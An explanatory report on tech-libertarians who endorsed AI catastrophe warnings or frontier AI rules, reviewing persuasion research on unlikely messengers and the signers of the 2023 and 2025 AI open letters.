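# Tech-libertarians who endorsed AI catastrophe warnings or rules for frontier AI

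## Who the tech-libertarians are and why their support is surprising

A tech-libertarian is someone in or near the technology industry who generally favours free markets and distrusts government control of technology. In 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI needed regulation before it did harm. Since then, several people who fit this description, or whom the public sees that way, have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or have backed rules for the companies that build it. Musk is the best known, and others include Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, the policy analyst Dean Ball, and several writers from the rationalist community, an online movement that discussed AI risk long before it was a public issue. The latest large case is a September 2026 call for a slowdown.

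People who work on AI policy care about these endorsements because new rules in the United States usually have to get past free-market voters, legislators, think tanks, writers and investors who start out opposed to new regulation. It seems plausible that these audiences would accept a warning from one of their own that they would ignore from a regulator or a campaigner. It seems equally plausible that they would ask what the speaker stands to gain, find something, and discount the warning.

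Most of the disputed rules concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death or very large damage from AI, whether people misuse it or lose control of it. Extinction risk is the narrower chance that AI ends humanity. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a country's hospitals and power plants would be a catastrophe but would not come close to ending humanity, so a person can worry a great deal about catastrophic risk and hardly at all about extinction risk.

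### How libertarian the industry is

Silicon Valley only half deserves its reputation for libertarianism. In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed founders and chief executives of technology companies for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). About one in six of the people they contacted replied, 691 in all. Only 23.5% wanted a state that defended the country, ran the police and otherwise left people alone to make as much money as they could, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors and even 43.8% of Democrats in the general public. Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton the year before, and large majorities wanted higher taxes on the rich and universal healthcare.

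On regulation, though, the same founders had views similar to those of Republican donors. About 82% thought it too hard to fire workers, and 70% did not want government to regulate Uber as strictly as taxis. Offered four combinations of views, 60% chose the one in which government taxes the wealthy to fund social programmes but does not tightly regulate business, far more than in any other group in the study. The survey team called this mixture "liberal-tarianism" in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, and reported that over 75% of founders rejected libertarian ideology. That figure is based on a demanding test of libertarianism. Many people who would never shrink the state to an army and a police force still think regulators mostly do harm, which is the attitude that matters for AI rules.

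Founders' dislike of regulation does not seem to come only from financial self-interest, though Broockman and colleagues allow that money plays a part. They asked half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Of the founders, 93% defended Uber and 96% defended the florists, in whom they had no stake. Majorities of ordinary Democrats and Republicans called the florists unfair. Founders also wanted public-sector unions to lose influence (72%) almost as often as private-sector unions (76%), although public-sector unions have much less to do with their businesses.

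This makes an endorsement of AI rules more surprising. A founder who opposed regulation only when it cost them money would presumably back a rule because it was profitable, but one who also opposes regulation on principle has to compromise that principle to back a rule. However, the survey is nearly ten years old and covered drones, self-driving cars and internet data, not frontier AI. Some prominent founders have also moved to the right since then.

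Musk is the hardest of the main figures to label. He calls himself a political moderate and rejects the word "conservative", while some critics call him far-right and others a "libertarian authoritarian". For years he gave money to both parties, but in 2022 he announced that he would no longer support Democrats, and his donations now go almost entirely to the right. His rocket company, SpaceX, also holds large government contracts. A free-market listener could reasonably doubt that Musk was ever a libertarian, in which case his 2024 endorsement of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, is much less surprising. Buterin prefers to speak of techno-optimism, and he favours technology that spreads power rather than concentrating it in one state or company. Ball is easier to label. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball (2026) calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy, with a conservative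 side that pulls against it.

### The rationalist community

The rationalist community consists of the writers and readers of two websites: LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex. Its members try to form accurate beliefs and act on them effectively, using probability theory and the psychology of bias. Many of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area and work with computers. A central worry since the community's early days has been an AI that is more intelligent than people and that nobody can control.

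Libertarians were the largest political group in LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results*, at 33.9% against 27.3% for liberals. That was 56 libertarians, and the organiser admitted to a mistake in how the form handled the answer "Other". In the next two years liberals came first, and libertarians came second with roughly a quarter of the answers each time. The respondents are volunteers, so none of these figures is a precise measure of the whole readership. A quarter is still a lot compared with effective altruism, a movement for evidence-based charity that shares many members with the rationalists, which had about 7% libertarians in 2024 and leans heavily to the left.

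The two groups also have financial ties. Musk, Buterin and the investor Peter Thiel have all donated to organisations close to the rationalists or supported figures in the community in other ways.

The overlap with rationalists makes it harder to present these people as surprising witnesses. A libertarian's support for limits on AI is roughly what readers would expect once they know that the writer is also a rationalist. Free-market think tanks had connected rationalists with such support by 2023, so they may see a libertarian from LessWrong as one more member of a group they already distrust.

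### What free-market critics say against AI rules

James Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, makes the usual case at length in *Rules for Robots*. He wrote it for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against government barriers to economic freedom. The paper's latest references date from September 2023.

Much of his paper is about what regulators do not know. He warns that they may fail to keep pace with the technology, and he complains that most proposals come without evidence that the problem exists or that the remedy would work. His own procedure has four steps: show that there is a problem, define the desired outcome, list the alternatives (including doing nothing), and rank them. He applies it to the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He thinks the letter fails the first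 step, because its signers assumed that more computing power means more danger and offered little support for the assumption.

Broughel also expects rules to protect companies that are already large, because licences keep newcomers out and big firms can best afford the lawyers they need as rules accumulate. Open-source developers, who publish their software for anyone to use, would suffer most, and he suspects that this may be the purpose of some proposals.

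On timing, Broughel would rather "wait and see" and deal with harms as they emerge, often under existing laws. He contrasts prevention, which relies on regulation from above, with resilience, which relies on markets making society rich enough to cope. He sets out eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Resilience is the best choice in four of them, and either approach might be best in the other four. Broughel takes this as a reason to make resilience the default, but the result depends a good deal on how he classified each scenario. Even where the risk is existential and a cheap solution is available, he lists "prevention or resilience" as the best choice. Readers who would list only prevention there will not find the tally persuasive.

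He concedes that waiting may not work for existential risks, though he presumes that early signs would appear first. He also accepts that the strictest oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he thinks legal limits on access would be reasonable for software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. So a critic of this kind could come to support a rule just by changing his estimate of the danger, without giving up any free-market principle. A trusted messenger might help change that estimate. Writing in May 2026, Ball thought it should already have changed, because he believed that AI systems capable of helping attackers against hospitals, banks and power plants already existed.

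### Regulatory capture and the self-interest objection

Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms, for example by keeping out competitors. This can happen without bribery. Suppose a new law requires a safety audit that costs $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half, so the law could reduce competition by driving out smaller firms.

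The self-interest objection is that someone supports a rule because it would benefit them or their company. People often confuse this with capture, which concerns what the rule does rather than why someone supports it. Sincere people can back a rule that ends up protecting incumbents, so proof of a speaker's sincerity does not answer the worry about capture. Someone acting from self-interest can also back a rule that happens to save lives, so even a well-drafted exemption for small firms does not show that the speaker's motives are sincere.

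What endorsers did later also adds to the objection. Broughel questions how seriously the signers of the pause letter took their own request, because Musk signed it and then launched his own AI company. Musk could answer that he joined a race he had failed to stop. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, so it matters what each person stood to gain or lose when they spoke.

### Four things a person can endorse

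News reports tend to say that somebody "backs AI regulation" or "warns about AI". Such phrases can cover any of four positions:

1. Concern about catastrophe. The person thinks AI could do enormous harm and that the danger deserves attention. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in May 2023 was of this kind, and it named no policy.
2. A particular law, with a text, thresholds and penalties. SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, had Governor Gavin Newsom not vetoed it in September 2024.
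3. A voluntary slowdown, in which companies hold back development without a legal order to do so.
4. A ban, in which governments forbid some kind of AI development, either for a fixed time or until developers meet certain conditions.

People who accept one position on the list may still reject a less radical one. Ball supports rules against catastrophic risk but opposes almost every other AI regulation, opposes pauses and bans, and is sceptical of extinction risk. He also defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than usual, counting only human misuse. A stricter libertarian might accept a voluntary slowdown but reject every law, because a voluntary slowdown coerces nobody. A libertarian economist might object to the slowdown in particular, because competitors who agree to hold back their products look very much like a cartel.

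The self-interest objection also applies differently in each case. Expressing concern requires almost no sacrifice. Whether a law serves a supporter's interests depends on whom it covers. A slowdown suits a company that has fallen behind, while a ban would hurt most firms that build frontier AI, though it might protect the products they already sell.

### How to tell whether an audience moved

Three kinds of evidence would show that an endorsement changed minds among free-market audiences.

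Changed survey answers are the most direct evidence that an endorsement changed minds. The cleanest design is to show people who oppose AI rules the same argument and randomly vary whose name is on it. Asking the same people before and after a real endorsement is weaker but still useful. A national poll showing majority support for AI rules is hardly any use here, since the majority may include no one who was ever opposed.

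Legislators' votes are stronger evidence in one respect, because a vote has consequences for the person who casts it. The votes that matter come from members who had opposed comparable bills, because long-standing supporters of technology regulation would have voted yes anyway.

Think tanks and writers leave a dated record of their positions. Broughel put the burden of proof on those who want regulation before harm occurs. If he or his institute later supported a rule for frontier AI that applies before harm occurs, and did so on tech-libertarian grounds, that would be close to the best evidence of this kind.

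Press coverage does not belong on the list. Journalists report alliances that seem unlikely, so a wave of articles about a libertarian who wants AI rules shows that editors were surprised, but not whether any reader changed position. Praise from AI safety campaigners doesn't belong either, because they already wanted the rules and would welcome a famous recruit whether or not any sceptic was listening. A libertarian rationalist who signs a letter after fearing AI for fifteen years is not a convert, because he was already worried.

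Even a real change of mind may have a cause other than the endorsement. Broughel himself expected the credible risks to become clearer as general AI came closer. A legislator who turned in favour of rules in 2026 may have listened to Musk or Ball, or may just have seen what the latest models could do. The evidence that an endorsement changed a sceptic's mind is stronger when the change comes soon afterwards, when the sceptic mentions the endorsement, and when other sceptics who saw the same technology but not the endorsement didn't change their minds.

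## What persuasion research says about unlikely messengers

A counter-stereotypical messenger takes a position opposite to the one the audience expects from that kind of person, such as a libertarian who asks for a new regulator. There is a good formal argument that sceptics should listen to such a speaker. But a listener who suspects the speaker's motives can use the same argument to justify ignoring the speaker almost entirely, and decades of experiments have not settled which reaction is more common.

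### Why a biased adviser can be useful

In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) used a model of a rational decision-maker with imperfect advisers to challenge the common assumption that a neutral adviser is best. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the model to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader of trouble in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. For example, a president who is inclined to send troops abroad learns little when a famously hawkish general agrees, because the general nearly always does, but if the general objects, there is probably something badly wrong with the plan.

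The same reasoning applies to rules for AI. In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a proposed rule is needed. A habitual opponent of rules has a 40% chance of endorsing it if it is needed and a 5% chance if it is not. Across 1,000 such proposals, the opponent would endorse 80 of the 200 needed rules and 40 of the 800 unneeded ones. Since 80 of those 120 endorsements are for needed rules, a listener who hears one should raise their estimate from 20% to about 67%.

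A habitual supporter of rules would endorse 90% of needed rules and 70% of unneeded ones. That makes 180 endorsements of needed rules and 560 of unneeded ones, so an endorsement raises belief that the rule is needed only to about 24%. The supporter misses fewer needed rules than the opponent does, but endorses so many unneeded ones that their support is weak evidence that a rule is needed.

Suppose also that the listener will back the rule only if it is more likely than not to be needed. Then the supporter cannot change the listener's decision, since an endorsement raises belief only to 24% and a refusal lowers it to about 8%, so only the opponent is worth asking. Calvert derived a more general result, that in reasonable circumstances a rational person should practise selective exposure (roughly, favouring sources that share their leanings), even when biased advice is no easier to get and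 has no other attraction. So a free-market legislator who ignores AI safety campaigners and listens to other free-marketeers is not necessarily closed-minded.

This reasoning gives less support to campaigners who publicise a single famous convert, because an opponent's refusal to endorse a rule is also evidence. Suppose five other opponents judged the same rule independently and refused to endorse it. A listener who takes all six into account should end up at about 17%, slightly below their starting estimate.

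### How suspicion changes the calculation

Private gain gives the opponent another reason to endorse the rule. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the opponent would gain privately from it. In that case, the opponent would endorse it with probability 0.8 whether or not it is needed. The overall chance of an endorsement is then 0.6 if the rule is needed and 0.425 if it is not. The listener's belief that the rule is needed rises only to about 26%, barely higher than after an endorsement from the habitual supporter.

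Much weaker suspicions also make the message less persuasive. If the listener sees a 10% chance of private gain, belief rises to only about 47%, and a listener who wants better than even odds no longer backs the rule. The table shows these results and three other variations, all for a listener who starts at 20%.

| What the listener believes about the speaker | Chance of endorsing a needed rule | Chance of endorsing an unneeded rule | Belief afterwards |
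|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual opponent with nothing to gain | 0.40 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Habitual supporter | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Opponent, 10% chance of private gain | 0.44 | 0.125 | 47% |
| Opponent, 50% chance of private gain | 0.60 | 0.425 | 26% |
| Equally likely to be an opponent or a supporter | 0.65 | 0.375 | 30% |
| Opponent who would pay a price for endorsing | 0.20 | 0.01 | 83% |
| Speaker who gains most when the rule is useless | 0.40 | 0.80 | 11% |

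A listener who isn't sure the speaker was ever an opponent, as may happen with a libertarian rationalist, ends up at only 30%. The figure rises if the listener can see that endorsing would lose the speaker friends or money, because that prospect makes speakers endorse rules less often, especially rules that aren't needed.

An endorsement can also make a listener less favourable to a rule. A company might profit from a rule that only keeps out competitors, but lose money on a rule that made AI safer, because it would have to change its own products. Its endorsement of a rule would then be evidence that the rule wouldn't make AI safer. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) studies a similar puzzle in elections, where negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion of them. The paper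 describes conditions in which a rational voter would react this way, though other researchers often attribute the reaction to motivated reasoning.

The people who know frontier AI best often have money in it. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a like-minded adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the like-minded adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader stops consulting the informed adviser. A free-market legislator choosing between Musk and a think-tank economist is in a similar position.

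### The mayor who spoke against his own side

Listeners may behave roughly as if they multiplied probabilities, even though they don't actually do so. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The experimenters varied whether his past ties were to industry or to environmental interests, and whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

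Participants discounted the lawyer for two reasons. When he had an environmental background, they thought he was sincere but suspected that his past had distorted his view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants doubted that he meant it, which the researchers called a reporting bias. In both cases he was less persuasive than when his speech went against expectations.

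The knowledge bias is the more troubling result for AI safety advocates, who tend to answer suspicion by insisting that the speaker is sincere. A free-market listener can accept that a libertarian rationalist is sincere and still think ten years on LessWrong have warped the rationalist's judgement.

Wood listed nine earlier studies in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest or expert and persuaded more people. She also noted that some experiments had not produced the predicted effect. In one, from 1968, a speaker who said just what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about.

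The pollution experiment also made persuasion fairly easy, because the researchers wrote the story so that participants would start out neutral. Wood thought the effect might fail when the speaker's position was far from the listener's own, since the listener might assume a hidden bias rather than accept that the facts had compelled the speaker to take that position. Free-market audiences usually start a long way from support for AI rules.

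### Surprising newspaper endorsements

Newspapers' presidential endorsements offer a test outside the laboratory, because readers know which way the papers lean. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that endorsements win over some readers, and that surprising ones win over more. An earlier version of the study, Knight and Chiang (2008), matched daily survey interviews from the 2000 and 2004 campaigns with the date each person's newspaper published its endorsement. Of the 32,014 people in the sample, 12% were interviewed after the endorsement appeared.

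From each newspaper's ownership and the politics of its readers, Knight and Chiang estimated how likely it was to endorse the Democrat. In 2000 the figure was 90% for the *New York Times* and 17% for the *Dallas Morning News*. In their model, a newspaper endorses the Democrat when its information about the candidates' relative quality passes a threshold p, which is higher for newspapers further to the right. The weight a rational reader gives to that endorsement is

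φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at p and Φ is the share of the curve below p. In other words, it is the average strength of the information that passes the threshold. With the estimates above, an endorsement of Al Gore would have had a weight of about 0.2 from the *New York Times* and about 1.5 from the *Dallas Morning News*.

Voters did respond more to surprising endorsements than to predictable ones. The predictable endorsements, of Gore in New York and George W. Bush in Dallas, won over less than 1% of readers. The surprising ones, by the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times*, each won over about 3%. When the researchers ignored credibility, they could not distinguish the average effect of an endorsement from zero.

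This is good evidence for Calvert's reasoning, though 3% of readers is not many and the result is somewhat fragile. It weakened when Knight and Chiang allowed each newspaper's readers to follow their own trend over the campaign, and it lost statistical significance when they estimated a newspaper's leanings from everyone in its market instead of its actual readers. The effect was much stronger among political moderates, so a surprising endorsement may mainly sway people who are not strongly committed.

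### Conservatives who accept climate science

Of the well-studied subjects, climate change is the closest to AI risk, since people who dislike regulation have reason to resist warnings about either. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs summarised their climate experiments in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), an article for the political science blog The Monkey Cage. After a pilot with 970 people, they recruited 1,338 people online and showed them a news story in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. Some participants saw only the story, while others also read a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

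Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the correction when it came from a Republican. The advantage was largest when people were asked whether climate change is a serious problem, where a Republican source did up to 15% better than a scientist. Even Democrats agreed more after a correction from a Republican than after one from a Democrat. The Monkey Cage article also cites Adam Berinsky, who found Republicans especially effective at countering the rumour that healthcare reform would create "death panels".

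In the main experiment, the competing corrections gave the same facts, so the differences do seem to come from the messenger. But only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, which leaves fewer than 70 in each group on average. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) reports less encouraging results from an experiment on Covid-19, climate change and vaccines. Partisan messengers had little effect, and appeals to scientific consensus never did better than a plain correction.

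Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues tested the idea with ordinary advertising rather than inside a survey. According to The Journalist's Resource, they ran online videos for a month in the summer of 2019 in two competitive congressional districts, one near St Louis and one near Atlanta. The speakers were the evangelical academic Katharine Hayhoe, a retired Air Force general, the former Republican congressman Bob Inglis, and Jerry Taylor, president of a centrist think tank. The researchers randomly chose which postal areas would get the videos, and people in those areas received about seven each on average. Afterwards they surveyed 1,600 people, including 540 Republicans.

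| Share who agreed | Republicans, no videos | Republicans, videos | Democrats, no videos | Democrats, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans cause it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | – | – |

These are large effects for advertisements that people could easily ignore, but every video had a speaker chosen to appeal to the right, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. On the two questions with figures for both parties, Democrats became more convinced by almost as much as Republicans, although fewer of them were left to convince. If the speakers' conservative credentials were the main cause, the gap would probably be bigger. The videos may have worked simply because they gave people good information. The study also did not establish how long the effects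 lasted or whether the videos would work in heavily Republican districts.

### Trump and the Covid vaccine

In 2021 many Republicans were refusing the Covid-19 vaccine, and Donald Trump had recommended it on Fox News. For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), Larsen, Ryan and colleagues turned his remarks into a 27-second advertisement. They spent almost $100,000 showing it on YouTube in 1,014 randomly chosen counties and counted vaccinations, a much harder test than asking people their opinions.

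The average treated county recorded about 103 extra vaccinations, or roughly 104,000 across all treated counties, at about a dollar each. That would be very cheap if the estimate is right, but it is very uncertain. The p-value was 0.097, which misses the usual standard even on a more lenient one-tailed test, and the result was also not significant when the researchers measured vaccination rates and weighted larger counties more heavily. The advertisement also seemed to work less well in the counties where Trump was most popular, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were simply following their leader.

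Survey experiments have produced different results on whether Trump could persuade conservatives to get a COVID-19 vaccine. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed videos to 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who saw Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get it. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* reports a trial from April 2021 that found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially effective with conservatives. It attributes this to timing, because earlier studies had asked about a hypothetical vaccine, whereas by that spring half of American adults had received a dose and the rest had firmer views.

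*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the largest and most discouraging study, reported ten experiments with 85,191 respondents between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, telling people that Trump had endorsed a vaccine reduced their willingness to take it by about 9 percentage points on average. Strong Republicans became more willing and Democrats less. Trump was hardly speaking against type, since his administration was trying to get a vaccine approved quickly and an election was weeks away. Democrats may well have suspected a private motive, in which case their reaction is what would be expected of suspicious listeners.

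The researchers tried again in the spring of 2021 with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. None of the eight endorsements they tested, including Trump's, clearly raised willingness to get vaccinated on average. Joe Biden's endorsement reduced it by about 10 points and Barack Obama's by about 11. Democrats in the sample also reacted badly, which surprised the researchers. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, had raised willingness by 5.5 points the previous autumn but no longer did.

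Baxter-King and colleagues found that plain information did better. A description of the expected winter surge and of what boosters do made people over 8 points more willing to get a booster, with similar effects in both parties. Other factual messages had no effect, but they did not divide the parties as Trump's first endorsement had. This suggests that an AI policy campaign might gain more from a clear demonstration of what a model can do than from a famous endorser.

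### Messages that people watch and ignore

In January 2021, around the time of the attack on the US Capitol, two prominent Republicans, Arnold Schwarzenegger and Mitch McConnell, each gave a speech defending democracy that contradicted much of their party. Commentators found both speeches very persuasive. In *Null Effects of Pro-Democracy Speeches by U.S. Republicans*, Wuttke, Sichart and Foos (2024) showed one of the speeches to about half of roughly 660 Trump voters. The rest watched Ronald Reagan talk about space exploration.

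Most viewers could identify what the speeches were about, but the speeches did not change their views on democracy, political violence or whether a losing candidate should concede, or their choice of candidates in a hypothetical election. The sample was large enough that the speeches probably had a small effect at most. People who watched Reagan, however, became considerably more supportive of spending on space. A Republican politician could therefore persuade these voters, but not on a subject that had filled the news for weeks and on which they had probably made up their minds.

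If this explanation is right, an unlikely messenger is most likely to persuade free-market listeners about AI while most of them have no firm opinion, before party leaders and think tanks take sides.

### When the group expels the speaker

An audience can also explain the surprise by deciding that the speaker was never really one of them. Bob Inglis, the clearest example in this literature, lost his Republican primary in South Carolina in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. Many factors affect a primary, so his defeat does not prove that voters punished him for his climate views, but other Republican politicians could easily have concluded that it did.

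Expulsion matters because it makes the speaker's later endorsements less persuasive. In the example at the start, a habitual opponent's endorsement moves a listener from 20% to 67%. If the audience then treats the opponent as a supporter, the next endorsement moves a listener from 20% to only 24%. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans who accept climate science may persuade people partly because they risk their careers by doing so. That risk also discourages others from following them, so a movement may gain an admired dissenter without converting anyone in office.

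Still, Inglis remained of some use as a messenger. Nine years after his defeat, he was one of the four speakers in the videos that Goldberg and colleagues tested, and the campaign as a whole won over some Republicans. Voters in competitive districts may be more forgiving than South Carolina primary voters.

Short survey experiments would probably miss expulsion. Researchers mostly ask participants what they think about the issue a few minutes after the message, but a group takes weeks or months to turn on a member. To detect expulsion, researchers would also have to ask participants about the speaker and survey them again later.

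### Why the findings may not carry over to AI

Most of this research concerns climate change, vaccines or elections. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet, so a conservative who accepts this is passing on an established finding. A libertarian who warns of an AI catastrophe is making a forecast on which informed people disagree, so listeners can more easily attribute it to temperament or bad judgement.

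The studies also measure belief in a danger, which is not the same as support for a law against it. Goldberg and colleagues warned that changing basic beliefs about the climate does not always increase support for policies. The gap between belief and support is likely to be wider among libertarians, who can accept that AI is dangerous and still expect regulators to make things worse.

A Republican who hears a climate warning from another Republican responds both to the surprise and to their shared party, and most of these experiments cannot separate the two effects. Libertarians in technology have no party of comparable size and no leader with Trump's following, so they may feel less pressure to follow or expel one of their own. Taylor, who spent many years at the libertarian Cato Institute, comes closest to being a tech-libertarian among the speakers in these studies, but the published figures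 combine his results with those of the other three speakers in the climate videos.

The most serious gap in this research is that none of the speakers owned a company that the proposed policy would regulate. The mayoral candidate in the 1978 experiment comes closest, because he had votes to win, and participants discounted him when he said what his audience wanted to hear. Otherwise, these experiments don't show whether real listeners react to a financial stake as strongly as in the invented example, where belief falls from 67% to 26%. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing free-market voters the same libertarian's endorsement of an AI rule and telling half of them that he owns shares in an AI company.

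## Silicon Valley signers of the open letters of 2023 and 2025

Several signers of the three best-known open letters on AI owned or ran companies that new rules would affect, unlike the speakers in the persuasion experiments. The letters are therefore a useful test of how free-market audiences treat a speaker with something to gain, but a poor test of how they treat a libertarian, because hardly any of the famous signers were libertarians.

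### What each text asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

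The letter also contained a long list of permanent measures, including new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. Developers would follow safety protocols that made their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which puts the burden of proof on developers, where Broughel and other free-market critics do not want it. A libertarian who could accept a voluntary pause would still have had to endorse all of these measures to sign. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) stressed that the organisers did not want to halt AI research in general or stop people using products already on the market.

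Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. Its one sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. A strict libertarian could sign it and still expect governments to make the problem worse. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* went further, quoting its director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying it was not too early for "guardrails" and new institutions.

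The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Governments would lift the ban only after broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and only with "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures.

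Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed all three texts, said the last one was not a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition. Under the second, a company that satisfied every scientist would still need the public's permission to build its product, which is hard for a libertarian to accept.

The pause letter seems to have made things harder for the two that followed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the rationalist blogger thezvi recalls declining to sign it but being glad at the time that it existed, and later deciding that this was a mistake. Thezvi complains that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as though they must all have wanted a pause in 2023.

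### Who signed

The table sorts some of the best-known signers from technology and science by their position when they signed. The names for the pause letter come from Fortune (2023) and EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*. The 2025 names come from the institute's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website dates later than the launch.

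| Text | Heads of AI companies | Investors and other founders | No AI business of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Emad Mostaque (Stability AI), Connor Leahy (Conjecture) | Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX), Jaan Tallinn (Skype), Evan Sharp (Pinterest), Chris Larsen (Ripple) | Steve Wozniak (co-founder of Apple), Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mustafa Suleyman (Inflection AI), Emad Mostaque | Bill Gates (Microsoft) | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Martin Hellman |
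| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None among the announced names | Richard Branson (Virgin) | Steve Wozniak, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the leading laboratories, all signed the extinction statement, which was the only one of the three texts that called for no action by them. None of them was among the prominent signers of the pause letter or the 2025 statement.

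Musk is the only person in the table with much of a free-market reputation, and even his is doubtful. Larsen made his money in cryptocurrency, an industry with many libertarians, but that is weak evidence of his own politics. Wozniak has campaigned for net neutrality, which is a form of regulation. Tallinn co-founded the institute that wrote the pause letter, so his signature was unsurprising.

Three tech-libertarians, Peter Thiel, Vitalik Buterin and the investor Marc Andreessen, appear in neither the Center's list of leading signers nor the institute's 2025 announcement. Andreessen attacked the whole campaign in June 2023, and Dean Ball publicly opposed the 2025 statement.

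### Altman asks for licences, then changes his mind

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. He suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript: Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). The Republican senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power stations, which nobody may build without a licence, and asked if AI tools should need one too. Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." He also agreed that an agency should be able to take a licence away.

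GeekWire (2023) noted the "marked contrast" between Altman's support for regulation and the stance of earlier industry leaders. It reported that he wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. Senator Graham asked why he was so willing to have an agency, and Altman answered that OpenAI had been open about the technology's downsides as well as its benefits. Graham told him he was on the right track, but Altman had hardly converted him, since Graham had raised the comparison with nuclear licensing himself. John Kennedy, a more sceptical Republican, warned that Congress might rush to regulate something it did not understand.

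Altman could point to some restraints on OpenAI's greed. He explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) that a non-profit controlled the company and that legal commitments capped what investors and employees could earn. But a company with capped profits can still want fewer competitors.

Sam Altman had just asked Congress for a licensing system at the hearing, so critics could easily read the extinction statement as the start of a lobbying campaign, even though the statement alone would not have earned OpenAI any money. His signature also cast some of that suspicion on the academics who signed with him.

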